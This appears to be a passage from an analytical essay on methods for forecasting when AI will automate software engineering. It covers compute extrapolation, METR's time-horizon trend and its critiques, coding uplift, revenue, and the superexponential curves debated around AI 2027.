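His further claim, that differences in horizon length matter little across twelve orders of magnitude, is harder to accept. Going from one-second to one-year data points adds seven and a half orders of magnitude to the computing power required. Computing power would take more than 13 years to grow that much at the rate Cotra expected, and about seven years at the rate Epoch measured.

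David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, raised a subtler objection. Cotra estimated that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this partly on comparing other human inventions with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, although algorithms improved enormously over that time. Most of the evidence therefore had nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020, which the estimate was supposed to describe. Alexander thought that everyone, himself included, might have missed this.

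The AI Futures Project has since stopped using the brain to estimate how much effective compute the milestone needs. It argues that trends in benchmark scores are now better evidence. This change replaces the weakest input to the method, but the forecasts still depend on projections of computing power.

### Whether one number can determine capability

Yudkowsky also doubted that a single scale like effective compute could capture the discoveries that matter most. Nobody could have built a good aeroplane in 1900 by spending more on the methods of the time, but by 1920 engineers could build one. If advanced AI needs a similar discovery, earlier methods may be unable to produce it with any amount of computation.

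Alexander answers that no such break had happened by early 2026, and that performance had mostly risen predictably with effective compute. The nearest thing to a break was the arrival around 2024 of models that use much more computation while answering a question. He considers this too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. Still, it showed that the amount of computation used to train a model does not fully determine what it can do. GATE allows for this by letting extra computation during use make up for less training computation, within limits.

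A bigger omission, in both GATE and Davidson's model, is the supply and quality of training data. If a company reached the required total but lacked good examples of, say, year-long research projects, the calculated date would be too early. Epoch AI's researchers add that an algorithmic improvement may be worth more at one scale of computation than at another. The evidence so far supports using effective compute to summarize past progress, but a forecast also relies on it for tasks that no AI has yet done.

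### Bounds instead of a date

The best defence of the method is that it works without a precise estimate of the computing power required. A forecaster can take the lowest and highest plausible values and work out the range of dates they allow. Sarma and colleagues give a reason to take such ranges seriously, which is that trends in computing follow from the economics of hardware and investors' large bets, and so carry information about the future. At recent growth rates, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the milestone by only about a year. Someone who thinks the milestone is 50 years away therefore has to argue that growth will slow sharply, that the requirement is enormous, or that computation is not the main obstacle.

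The late end of the range is still uncertain. GATE's default limits allow chips and algorithms together to improve a billionfold, which would take the toy example from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10³⁵ FLOP with no increase in spending. That is more than enough to meet a requirement of 10³³ FLOP, but a requirement of 10⁴⁰ would also take 20,000 times today's spending, so the date could be very distant or never come.

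Forecasters can also make the range too narrow. Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified the likely reason a few years earlier. Cotra used a wide distribution for the computing requirement but single fixed values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices, so her model included almost no uncertainty about the speed of progress.

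## Extending a measured trend to a milestone

Computing power is an input to AI, so forecasters who start from it have to assume how much capability a given amount will produce. They can instead measure capability directly, fit a line to the results, and extend it to the level the milestone requires. The best-known such measure is METR's time horizon. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when coding will be automated, despite its flaws.

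### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six are fragments of a developer's work that take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One of these, which takes about an hour, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The last seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each.

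METR first had people do most of the tasks. It hired software engineers and specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human results.

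Each AI then attempted each task about eight times without human help, and a program scored the results. A one-hour task is one that takes a skilled person an hour, even if the AI finishes it in three minutes.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each AI's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the chance is 50%. Suppose the logarithms are to base 2, β is 0.6, and an AI has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Its chance of success is 97% on a one-minute task, 80% on a 12-minute task and 20% on a five-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that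 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

An AI with a 50% horizon of one hour can mostly do some one-hour tasks reliably and others not at all, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, it got the same result every time in 83% of cases. METR's curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. Letting an AI retry a failed task will therefore often not help.

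The choice of success rate matters when a milestone requires reliable work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the simple explanation that agents succeed less often at longer tasks because they have a fixed chance of failing in each minute, as a radioactive atom has a fixed chance of decaying. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than this, as one would expect if tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would require many more tasks, which would also have to be very short and therefore hard to time accurately.

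### Doubling times for different periods and tasks

The 50% horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), about four minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Other periods and tasks give different slopes.

| Models and tasks | Doubling time |
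|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks, 50% success | 207 days |
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks, 80% success | 204 days |
| 2024 models only, original tasks | 143 days |
| Since 2024, original tasks, as of January 2026 | 109 days |
| Since 2024, revised tasks, as of January 2026 | 89 days |
| Late 2023 through 2024, SWE-bench Verified | About 70 days |

SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of repairs to public software projects, shows a very short doubling time, which may come from how people estimated the length of its tasks. The annotators apparently underestimated the length of the easiest tasks most, which makes early models look weaker and later growth look faster.

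The estimated doubling time fell from 109 to 89 days when METR replaced part of its task collection. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so a slightly different underlying trend. It considers the new collection better overall, but a doubling time still depends on the tasks as well as on AI progress.

The choice of period can matter even for a forecast less than a year ahead. In early 2026 Cotra, who had joined METR, forecast AI's software engineering ability at the end of the year. The best 50% horizon was then about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Within about a month her forecasts felt much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

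### Working out a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the waiting time is

doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

Suppose the best 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and the milestone requires 2,000 hours, or one year of human work. That is 645 times the current horizon, or 9.3 doublings. Kokotajlo's median requirement for the Automated Coder was one year at the time. He had lowered it from three years because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, so the table includes both requirements.

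| Doubling time | One work year | Three work years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| 4 months | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 7 months | October 2031 | September 2032 |

As with computing power, the forecast date depends more on the growth rate than on the requirement. Tripling the requirement adds 1.6 doublings, which delays the date by five to eleven months. Lengthening the doubling time from 89 days to seven months delays it by more than three years.

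It also matters more than the starting value. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model on METR's chart at the time. Starting from four hours instead of 3.1 moves the dates only one to three months earlier.

Kwa and colleagues made a similar calculation in 2025 for a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, they estimated a 50% chance of reaching that horizon by the end of 2027. They produced these ranges by repeatedly resampling their tasks, runs and models, so the ranges do not account for the possibility that the trend changes or fails to apply to real work. The researchers thought those possibilities made up most of their uncertainty.

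*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a full work year and calls the resulting dates an extrapolation, not a forecast that AI will replace software products. It follows METR's rule of leaving out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours when fitting the trend. The rule keeps unreliable measurements out of the fit, but it also excludes the newest and strongest models, which would be the first to show a change of pace.

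### Errors in the human times

All these horizons depend on how long people took. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculates the trend with the uncertainty in human times included. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is reassuring for the forecast, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. In the worked example, where the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 2.3 would move the date by about five months.

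ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length. If METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, those engineers finished them faster than the engineers who did the easy tasks would have. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

A bigger problem for the date is whose working time the milestone measures. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who normally maintain it. The AIs succeeded as often as METR's curve predicts from the contractors' times. METR mostly times people who are new to the code, whereas the Automated Coder has to replace a company's own engineers, who know its code well. If the milestone requires one year of work by those engineers, the equivalent on METR's scale could be 5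 to 18 years. That adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months if each doubling takes four months.

### Whether each doubling is equally hard

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption and used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how difficulty depends on how long a task takes humans. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises at a fairly steady rate elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold increases.

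To check their curve, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the 79 families of related tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the tasks they had set aside. Their curve did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models released around the time of GPT-4, which had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so today's starting point hardly changes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

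Their finding casts more doubt on the part of the line that nobody has measured. METR's tasks only go up to about 30 hours, and a work year is 67 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising at the same rate among longer tasks. The worked example assumes four months per doubling, which has AI reaching a work year in June 2029. If each doubling beyond 30 hours were half as hard as the ones before, the date would be June 2028. If each were twice as hard, it would be June 2031.

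Few tasks are available even near the top of the present range. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to calculate the original horizon took contractors eight hours or less. The human completion times are also less dependable than they appear on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian note that for 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human measurement and used an expert's estimate.

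They also calculated a general ability score for each AI, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. This suggests that METR's chart is a good record of how AI has improved on these tasks, even if the hours on its axis are somewhat misleading. A dated forecast needs those hours, though, because it states the requirement for the milestone in hours.

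### How far the horizon depends on the type of task

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. An AI can write a set of tests for such a task and then keep improving its program until it passes. It still makes mistakes and poor choices, but the tests reveal many of them, and it can correct those in its next attempt. The author gave AI two software projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years, and judged that it completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was of low quality.

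Redwood Research estimates that the horizon on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies is a half or a third of METR's. The horizons for the two kinds of task therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60. That is between five and six doublings, or about two years of progress at four months per doubling. Much of AI research falls between the two kinds, because experiments are expensive to run and researchers need judgement to interpret the results.

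Kwa and colleagues had found a milder version of this problem. They scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and AIs did worse on the messier ones. But performance on messy and clean tasks improved at similar rates, so messiness might delay the milestone without slowing the trend.

Records of real work now provide a better test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed the company's researchers' tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

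Naam uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than such estimates imply.

But the pace depends heavily on the choice of 80%. METR's formula, applied to the success rates OpenAI reports, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and more than two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon that rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough because they come from two success rates at each date and the 80% values are well below the task lengths OpenAI reported.

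Unclear instructions and broken tools could explain much of the difference. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible as given, an AI would have to succeed at almost 90% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam tried to adjust for this, but it is hard to know how much to adjust, because human engineers also receive unclear instructions and part of their job is to find out what the person meant.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes weak results on tasks that require judgement. METR asked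 AIs to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend has therefore continued on a more demanding set of tasks, but the tasks AI still does badly resemble the parts of research that a company would find hardest to hand over.

### Benchmarks and gaps

*AI 2027* used two models and favored benchmarks-and-gaps over the simpler time horizon extension. Benchmarks-and-gaps treats success on a benchmark as one stage on the way to the superhuman coder, then estimates how long the remaining stages will take.

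The benchmark is RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour research problems that METR also uses for its time horizons. The forecasters first estimate when AI will score 1.5, which they take to be the level of the best human. They then estimate the time horizon and doubling time at that date, and extend the horizon to a threshold. Finally, they add the estimated time for five further gaps and shorten the total to account for AI's help with research.

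Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI reaches the required score in January 2026. The horizon must then double six times, which takes 18 months at three months per doubling. Closing the five gaps, at three months each, takes another 15 months, so the superhuman coder arrives in October 2028, or earlier if AI speeds up the work.

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objects to almost every part of this. The author, a computational physicist, examined the code and found that it never uses the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to the RE-Bench scores. That curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027 for reaching the required score. The simulation used each forecaster's own range instead, which ran from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland.

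The curve was also a poor basis for predicting the date. It was S-shaped, with scores levelling off at a ceiling that is very hard to estimate from early data. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of 2.0. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the best fit was only slightly above the scores AI had already achieved. With any ceiling below 1.5, AI would never reach the required score.

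Lifland answered that the curve had informed the forecasters' ranges and agreed to make its role clearer. Later, titotal found that the original document listed those ranges in a table and withdrew the accusation of falsehood. But titotal still thought readers would assume that the simulation used the curve.

I think the criticism succeeds against the model's claim to rest on benchmark data.

The model can still help forecasters organise their judgement, because they have to state how long they expect each stage to take, but the extra stages do not make the date any more empirical.

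### Coding uplift

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Forecasters who use time horizons have to guess which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder milestone, and the AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon does. It finds the coding uplift at that milestone much easier to estimate.

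An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. The doubling time applies to uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Uplift would be 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty, and would reach 20x in May 2028.

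| Inputs | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Required uplift of 32x | 25 |

The present uplift matters most, but the evidence on it conflicts. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, because a METR study found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought its result was too low, since people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the other extreme, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4x in an April 2026 survey.

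Newer surveys have not settled the question. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff estimated speed-ups of up to 12x in informal polls in October. METR, which had spent over two months examining the company's data, considered these polls very weak evidence. Staff had answered with little effort, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Starting the formula at 12x would put the Automated Coder only four months away.

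The doubling time also comes largely from surveys. Anthropic's figures rose from 1.25x to 4x in about seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months for uplift minus 1. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. If employees always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion, the doubling time is still correct. But the two surveys are not quite comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

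A reader who commented on the forecast raised the more basic objection that speeding people up is different from replacing them. If AI instantly did 95% of an engineer's work but could not do the rest, the engineer would become 20 times as fast. But if the company laid off its engineers, nobody could do the remaining 5% and no software would get finished. An uplift of 20x would therefore not mean that the Automated Coder had arrived.

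The project's full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task and estimating how the tasks vary in difficulty. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes the date depend on how much harder the last few tasks are than the rest, and a survey of today's uplift provides little evidence about them.

### Revenue

The AI Futures Project also extrapolates the annual revenue of the leading AI company. It relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and has found that revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster guesses the leading company's annual revenue at the time it first builds the Automated Coder, converts that into an ECI score, and estimates when AI will reach that score.

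For example, if the required revenue were 100 times the present figure, AI would need to gain 30 points. At the project's estimate of 15 points a year, that would take two years. The forecasters expect revenue to multiply by five to seven each year, which is slower than this relationship implies. At sixfold annual growth, reaching the required revenue would take about two years and seven months.

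Revenue reflects what customers pay for real work, which no benchmark fully represents. But even if AI doesn't improve, revenue rises when a company raises its profit margins or uses more of its computers to serve customers. It's also hard to say what a company with an Automated Coder would earn, since it might keep the system for its own research.

### Whether agreement between the methods is evidence

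Time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became slightly more confident in his forecast. He says he chose the inputs without working out what dates they would produce.

As with averaged survey answers, the agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share their errors. Suppose each date is typically wrong by a year. The average of the three is then typically wrong by about seven months if the errors are independent, but by about eleven months if they have a correlation of 0.8, which is only slightly better than using one method.

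The measurements are fairly independent because METR's tests, employees' answers and company accounts come from different sources. A mistake in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans would not affect the revenue figures. If forecasts based on the three had given 2027, 2032 and 2045, at least two would have been badly wrong, but the actual dates were not that far apart.

The rest of the calculation is much less independent. All three methods in the full model rely on the same projection of effective compute, so if companies build data centres more slowly than expected, all the dates will be too early. The same people also chose the inputs, with the same general expectations about AI. They had plenty of freedom, since guesses at the time horizon required for a superhuman coder had ranged from a month and a half to ten years.

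The project acknowledges in a footnote that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs. The agreement between the methods would be more convincing if a separate group had chosen the inputs for each one without knowing the other groups' dates.

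Lifland and Halstead, who co-wrote the August forecast, both gave later dates than its model did. Lifland allowed for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data, which could delay the Automated Coder and so affect forecasts made by any method. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and reduced its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

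## Curves that reach infinity at a fixed date

A time horizon that doubles every 4.5 months grows quickly but always stays finite. In the simpler of their two models, Lifland and Jurkovic gave this exponential curve a 45–50% chance. They gave another 40–45% to a superexponential curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the remaining 10% to a curve whose doublings get longer. The 10% reductions make the superexponential horizon infinite on a date that can be calculated in advance. Choosing the superexponential curve over the exponential one has brought the coding milestone forward by between 20 months and five years, depending on the model.

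### Deriving the curve

Suppose the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*. The first *n* doublings then take

T₀ × [1 + (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² + … + (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹] = (T₀ ÷ *a*) × [1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ]

The term (1 − *a*)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so any number of doublings fits into a time of T₀ ÷ *a*. To find the horizon at time *t*, set the right-hand side equal to *t* and solve for *n*:

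*n* = ln(1 − *a* *t* ÷ T₀) ÷ ln(1 − *a*)

A horizon that starts at H₀ and doubles *n* times is H₀ × 2ⁿ, which is the same as

H(*t*) = H₀ × (1 − *a* *t* ÷ T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − *a*))

Lifland and Jurkovic's code contained only the sum, and titotal derived this last formula from it. The exponent is negative (about −6.6 when *a* is 10%), so the horizon grows without limit as *t* approaches T₀ ÷ *a* and the bracket falls to zero.

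The original central values were a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, a first doubling of 4.5 months and an *a* of 10%.

| Months since March 2025 | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | About 9,900 hours |
| 44 | 219 hours | About 19 billion hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The formula is meaningless after month 45. When titotal entered the year 2030, it returned a complex number. The simulation never ran that far because it stopped when the horizon reached the level the forecaster required.

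That required level also matters much less on the superexponential curve, because the curve is so steep near its end. On the exponential curve, AI reaches Jurkovic's 250 hours in month 45 and Lifland's ten work years in month 73. On the superexponential curve, it reaches them in months 29 and 37. The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of 80, which moves the date by more than two years on the exponential curve but by less than eight months on the superexponential one.

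The value of *a* matters far more.

| Cut per doubling (*a*) | Horizon after 24 months | Horizon after 36 months | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 64 hours | Never |
| 5% | 17 hours | 250 hours | September 2032 (month 90) |
| 10% | 38 hours | 9,900 hours | December 2028 (month 45) |
| 15% | 240 hours | Infinite | September 2027 (month 30) |

Lifland and Jurkovic gave ranges for most of their inputs but used exactly 10% for *a* in every superexponential run. In June 2025 titotal objected that they had not explained this choice, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. The caption of a graph in *AI 2027* gave the cut as 15% instead.

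### Why the starting horizon hardly matters

The date of infinity, T₀ ÷ *a*, does not depend on H₀. A Reddit user called mambo-12345 showed how strange this is by lowering the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. Starting there adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at 4.5 months each. But on the superexponential curve, AI would still reach 250 hours by month 45, compared with month 29 from the 15-minute start.

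In the full simulation, the median moved to 2035, because about half the runs did not use the superexponential curve. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that this exposed a fault, since nobody would expect a superhuman coder within a year or two of a 15-nanosecond horizon. He thought the fault made little difference to the published forecast, which always started from a 15-minute horizon.

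Lifland answered that the chance of superexponential growth depends on how long the horizon already is. His reasons for expecting doublings to get easier apply to long tasks, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower that chance. In May 2025 he changed the model so that the chance started at 25% and rose as the horizon grew, which made his median date five months later. He also replaced the fixed 10% with a range, which added about another month.

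AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, adds that if the present horizon were shorter, the present doubling time should be longer, so that it would be down to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reached 15 minutes. If the horizon started at 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and the horizon would reach infinity in about 160 years.

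This rule deals with the nanosecond test. But the date of infinity still depends only on the present doubling time and *a*, not separately on the present horizon, which METR can measure fairly directly. Lifland and Jurkovic's range for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, puts infinity anywhere from month 25 to month 90, and nobody has measured *a*.

### Other curves that fit the same data

"Superexponential" describes any growth faster than exponential, and titotal showed that the choice among such curves can greatly change a forecast. Fitted to METR's 11 data points, the AI 2027 formula gave an *a* of 8.4% and an infinite horizon by 2030. Another superexponential curve, which titotal called "quadexp", never becomes infinite. It fitted the same points about equally well but gave a horizon of a few months for 2030. With so few points, titotal would not fit anything more complicated than an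 exponential.

A larger 2026 analysis on LessWrong, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar result with newer data. It fitted four curves to METR's results and found that all four fit almost equally well.

| Curve for AI ability | 50% horizon of one month | 50% horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
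| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off at a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The author also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date. The analysis starts from a guess about the date and updates it with data, but METR's data did not change the guess at all. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would favour an exponential or something slightly faster. The author then added the older results and again found little difference between the curves.

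Other comparisons disagree about which curve fits best. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that in METR's original study, an exponential fitted substantially better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* argues for the hyperbola, but the date when its curve reaches infinity ranges from November 2025 to December 2027, depending on the exponent. The earliest of those dates have passed without AI's measured horizons becoming infinite.

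Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses a more demanding test, comparing how well each curve predicts results left out of the fit. A flexible curve can match the noise in past data, but that doesn't help it predict new data. Two separate straight lines best predicted the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, which means one exponential followed by a faster one. The change seems to have come from reasoning models, which do more computation before answering. This is evidence that progress sped up, but a faster exponential still doesn't reach infinity at any date.

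### The case for an infinite horizon

The AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit the past, and Lifland does not treat the recent speed-up as strong evidence for his curve. He also dropped one of the original arguments after titotal's critique. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them, and thought this pointed towards superexponential growth. But if an old model waited seven months for release and a new one waited only one, their release dates are closer together than the dates they were finished, so progress between them was slower than METR's chart suggests.

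Lifland now relies mainly on the argument that an AI better than human programmers at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must become infinite at some finite point, which no exponential curve does. Kwa and colleagues had made the same argument in METR's original paper. The AI 2027 appendix expressed more doubt, because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. By December, Lifland thought the probability of superexponential growth was higher than the 45% he had given it.

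He answers the earlier doubt by considering how an AI's success rate might change with task length. The 80% horizon is infinite if the rate rises as tasks get longer, or if it falls but levels off above 80%. It is finite only if the rate eventually drops below 80%, which he considers possible but less likely. The rate could rise because his definition gives the AI as much time as a person would take and a matching share of computing power, so longer tasks come with more of both.

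To test this, he imagines human programmers working 100 times as fast. If a programmer has probability *p* of completing a task in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 87% when *p* is 2%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmer can tell which one worked. Current AI often cannot tell which attempt worked when a task is hard to check, so the example applies more to a distant superintelligence than to the next few years.

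An infinite horizon seemed unreasonable to titotal, because a person with unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. An AI that could do 80% of thousand-year programming tasks would already be extraordinarily powerful. Zvi replied that the forecast is about exactly this kind of AI.

Neither side's argument establishes when the curve starts to rise noticeably faster than an exponential. A superhuman coder needs only a finite horizon, so if growth stayed close to exponential until well past ten work years, an infinite horizon later would not affect the forecast date for that coder. Lifland accepts that this could happen, but he expects the acceleration to become noticeable earlier.

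### Whether long tasks share skills

He expects it earlier because of the skills that tasks of different lengths require. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks mostly takes getting better at planning, dividing up work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Long tasks share these skills, so improvement on one should carry over to others. Kokotajlo had a similar intuition when the group began writing *AI 2027*. Lifland told AXRP that AI already seemed to Kokotajlo to be very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and to mainly need training on those.

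Lifland tried to estimate this without looking at what his numbers implied for the curve. His estimates for going from one hour to four hours, compared with one week to four weeks, implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last. Between weeks and years, they implied about 30%. Growth would then be closer to exponential at today's horizons and accelerate much more sharply later. He tried other formulas but found none that was as simple and matched his estimates better, so he kept the old one with a central value of 8%. He admits this is weak evidence, though there is little other evidence available.

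The opposite seems just as plausible to titotal. The 10% rule implies that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes only about 60% as much progress as going from one-day to two-day tasks. But language models learn from examples, and people have written far more tutorials for short tasks. An amateur might finish a week-long job by following instructions and copying code, whereas a year-long job needs someone with years of experience.

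Zvi agrees with Lifland because he thinks a person who can sustain a project for a year has already solved most of the problems of sustaining one for ten years. People struggle with ten-year projects mainly because they age and their lives change, problems that AI doesn't have. The main obstacle for AI is that errors accumulate. If an AI had a fixed chance of making an unrecoverable mistake in each hour, its horizon would double whenever that chance halved, and would be infinite only if the chance reached zero. The argument therefore depends on how well AI can recover from its mistakes.

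Redwood Research believes that AI can already do this on software tasks that are easy to check, and that each doubling on such tasks is now easier than the last. If Redwood is right, progress on these tasks and progress on tasks that are hard to check could follow different curves for years.

### Human time and intrinsic difficulty

Part of the disagreement is about what a horizon measures. Lifland measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, so an AI that can do everything people can do has an infinite horizon, even if there are harder problems that neither could solve. Some of his critics think of length as intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task. Some tasks will always have too many steps for an AI, however capable it becomes, so its horizon on this scale stays finite and could grow exponentially forever.

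METR's chart uses human time, which supports Lifland's position. The AI Futures Project adds that nobody has proposed an intrinsic measure precise enough to extrapolate to a clear milestone.

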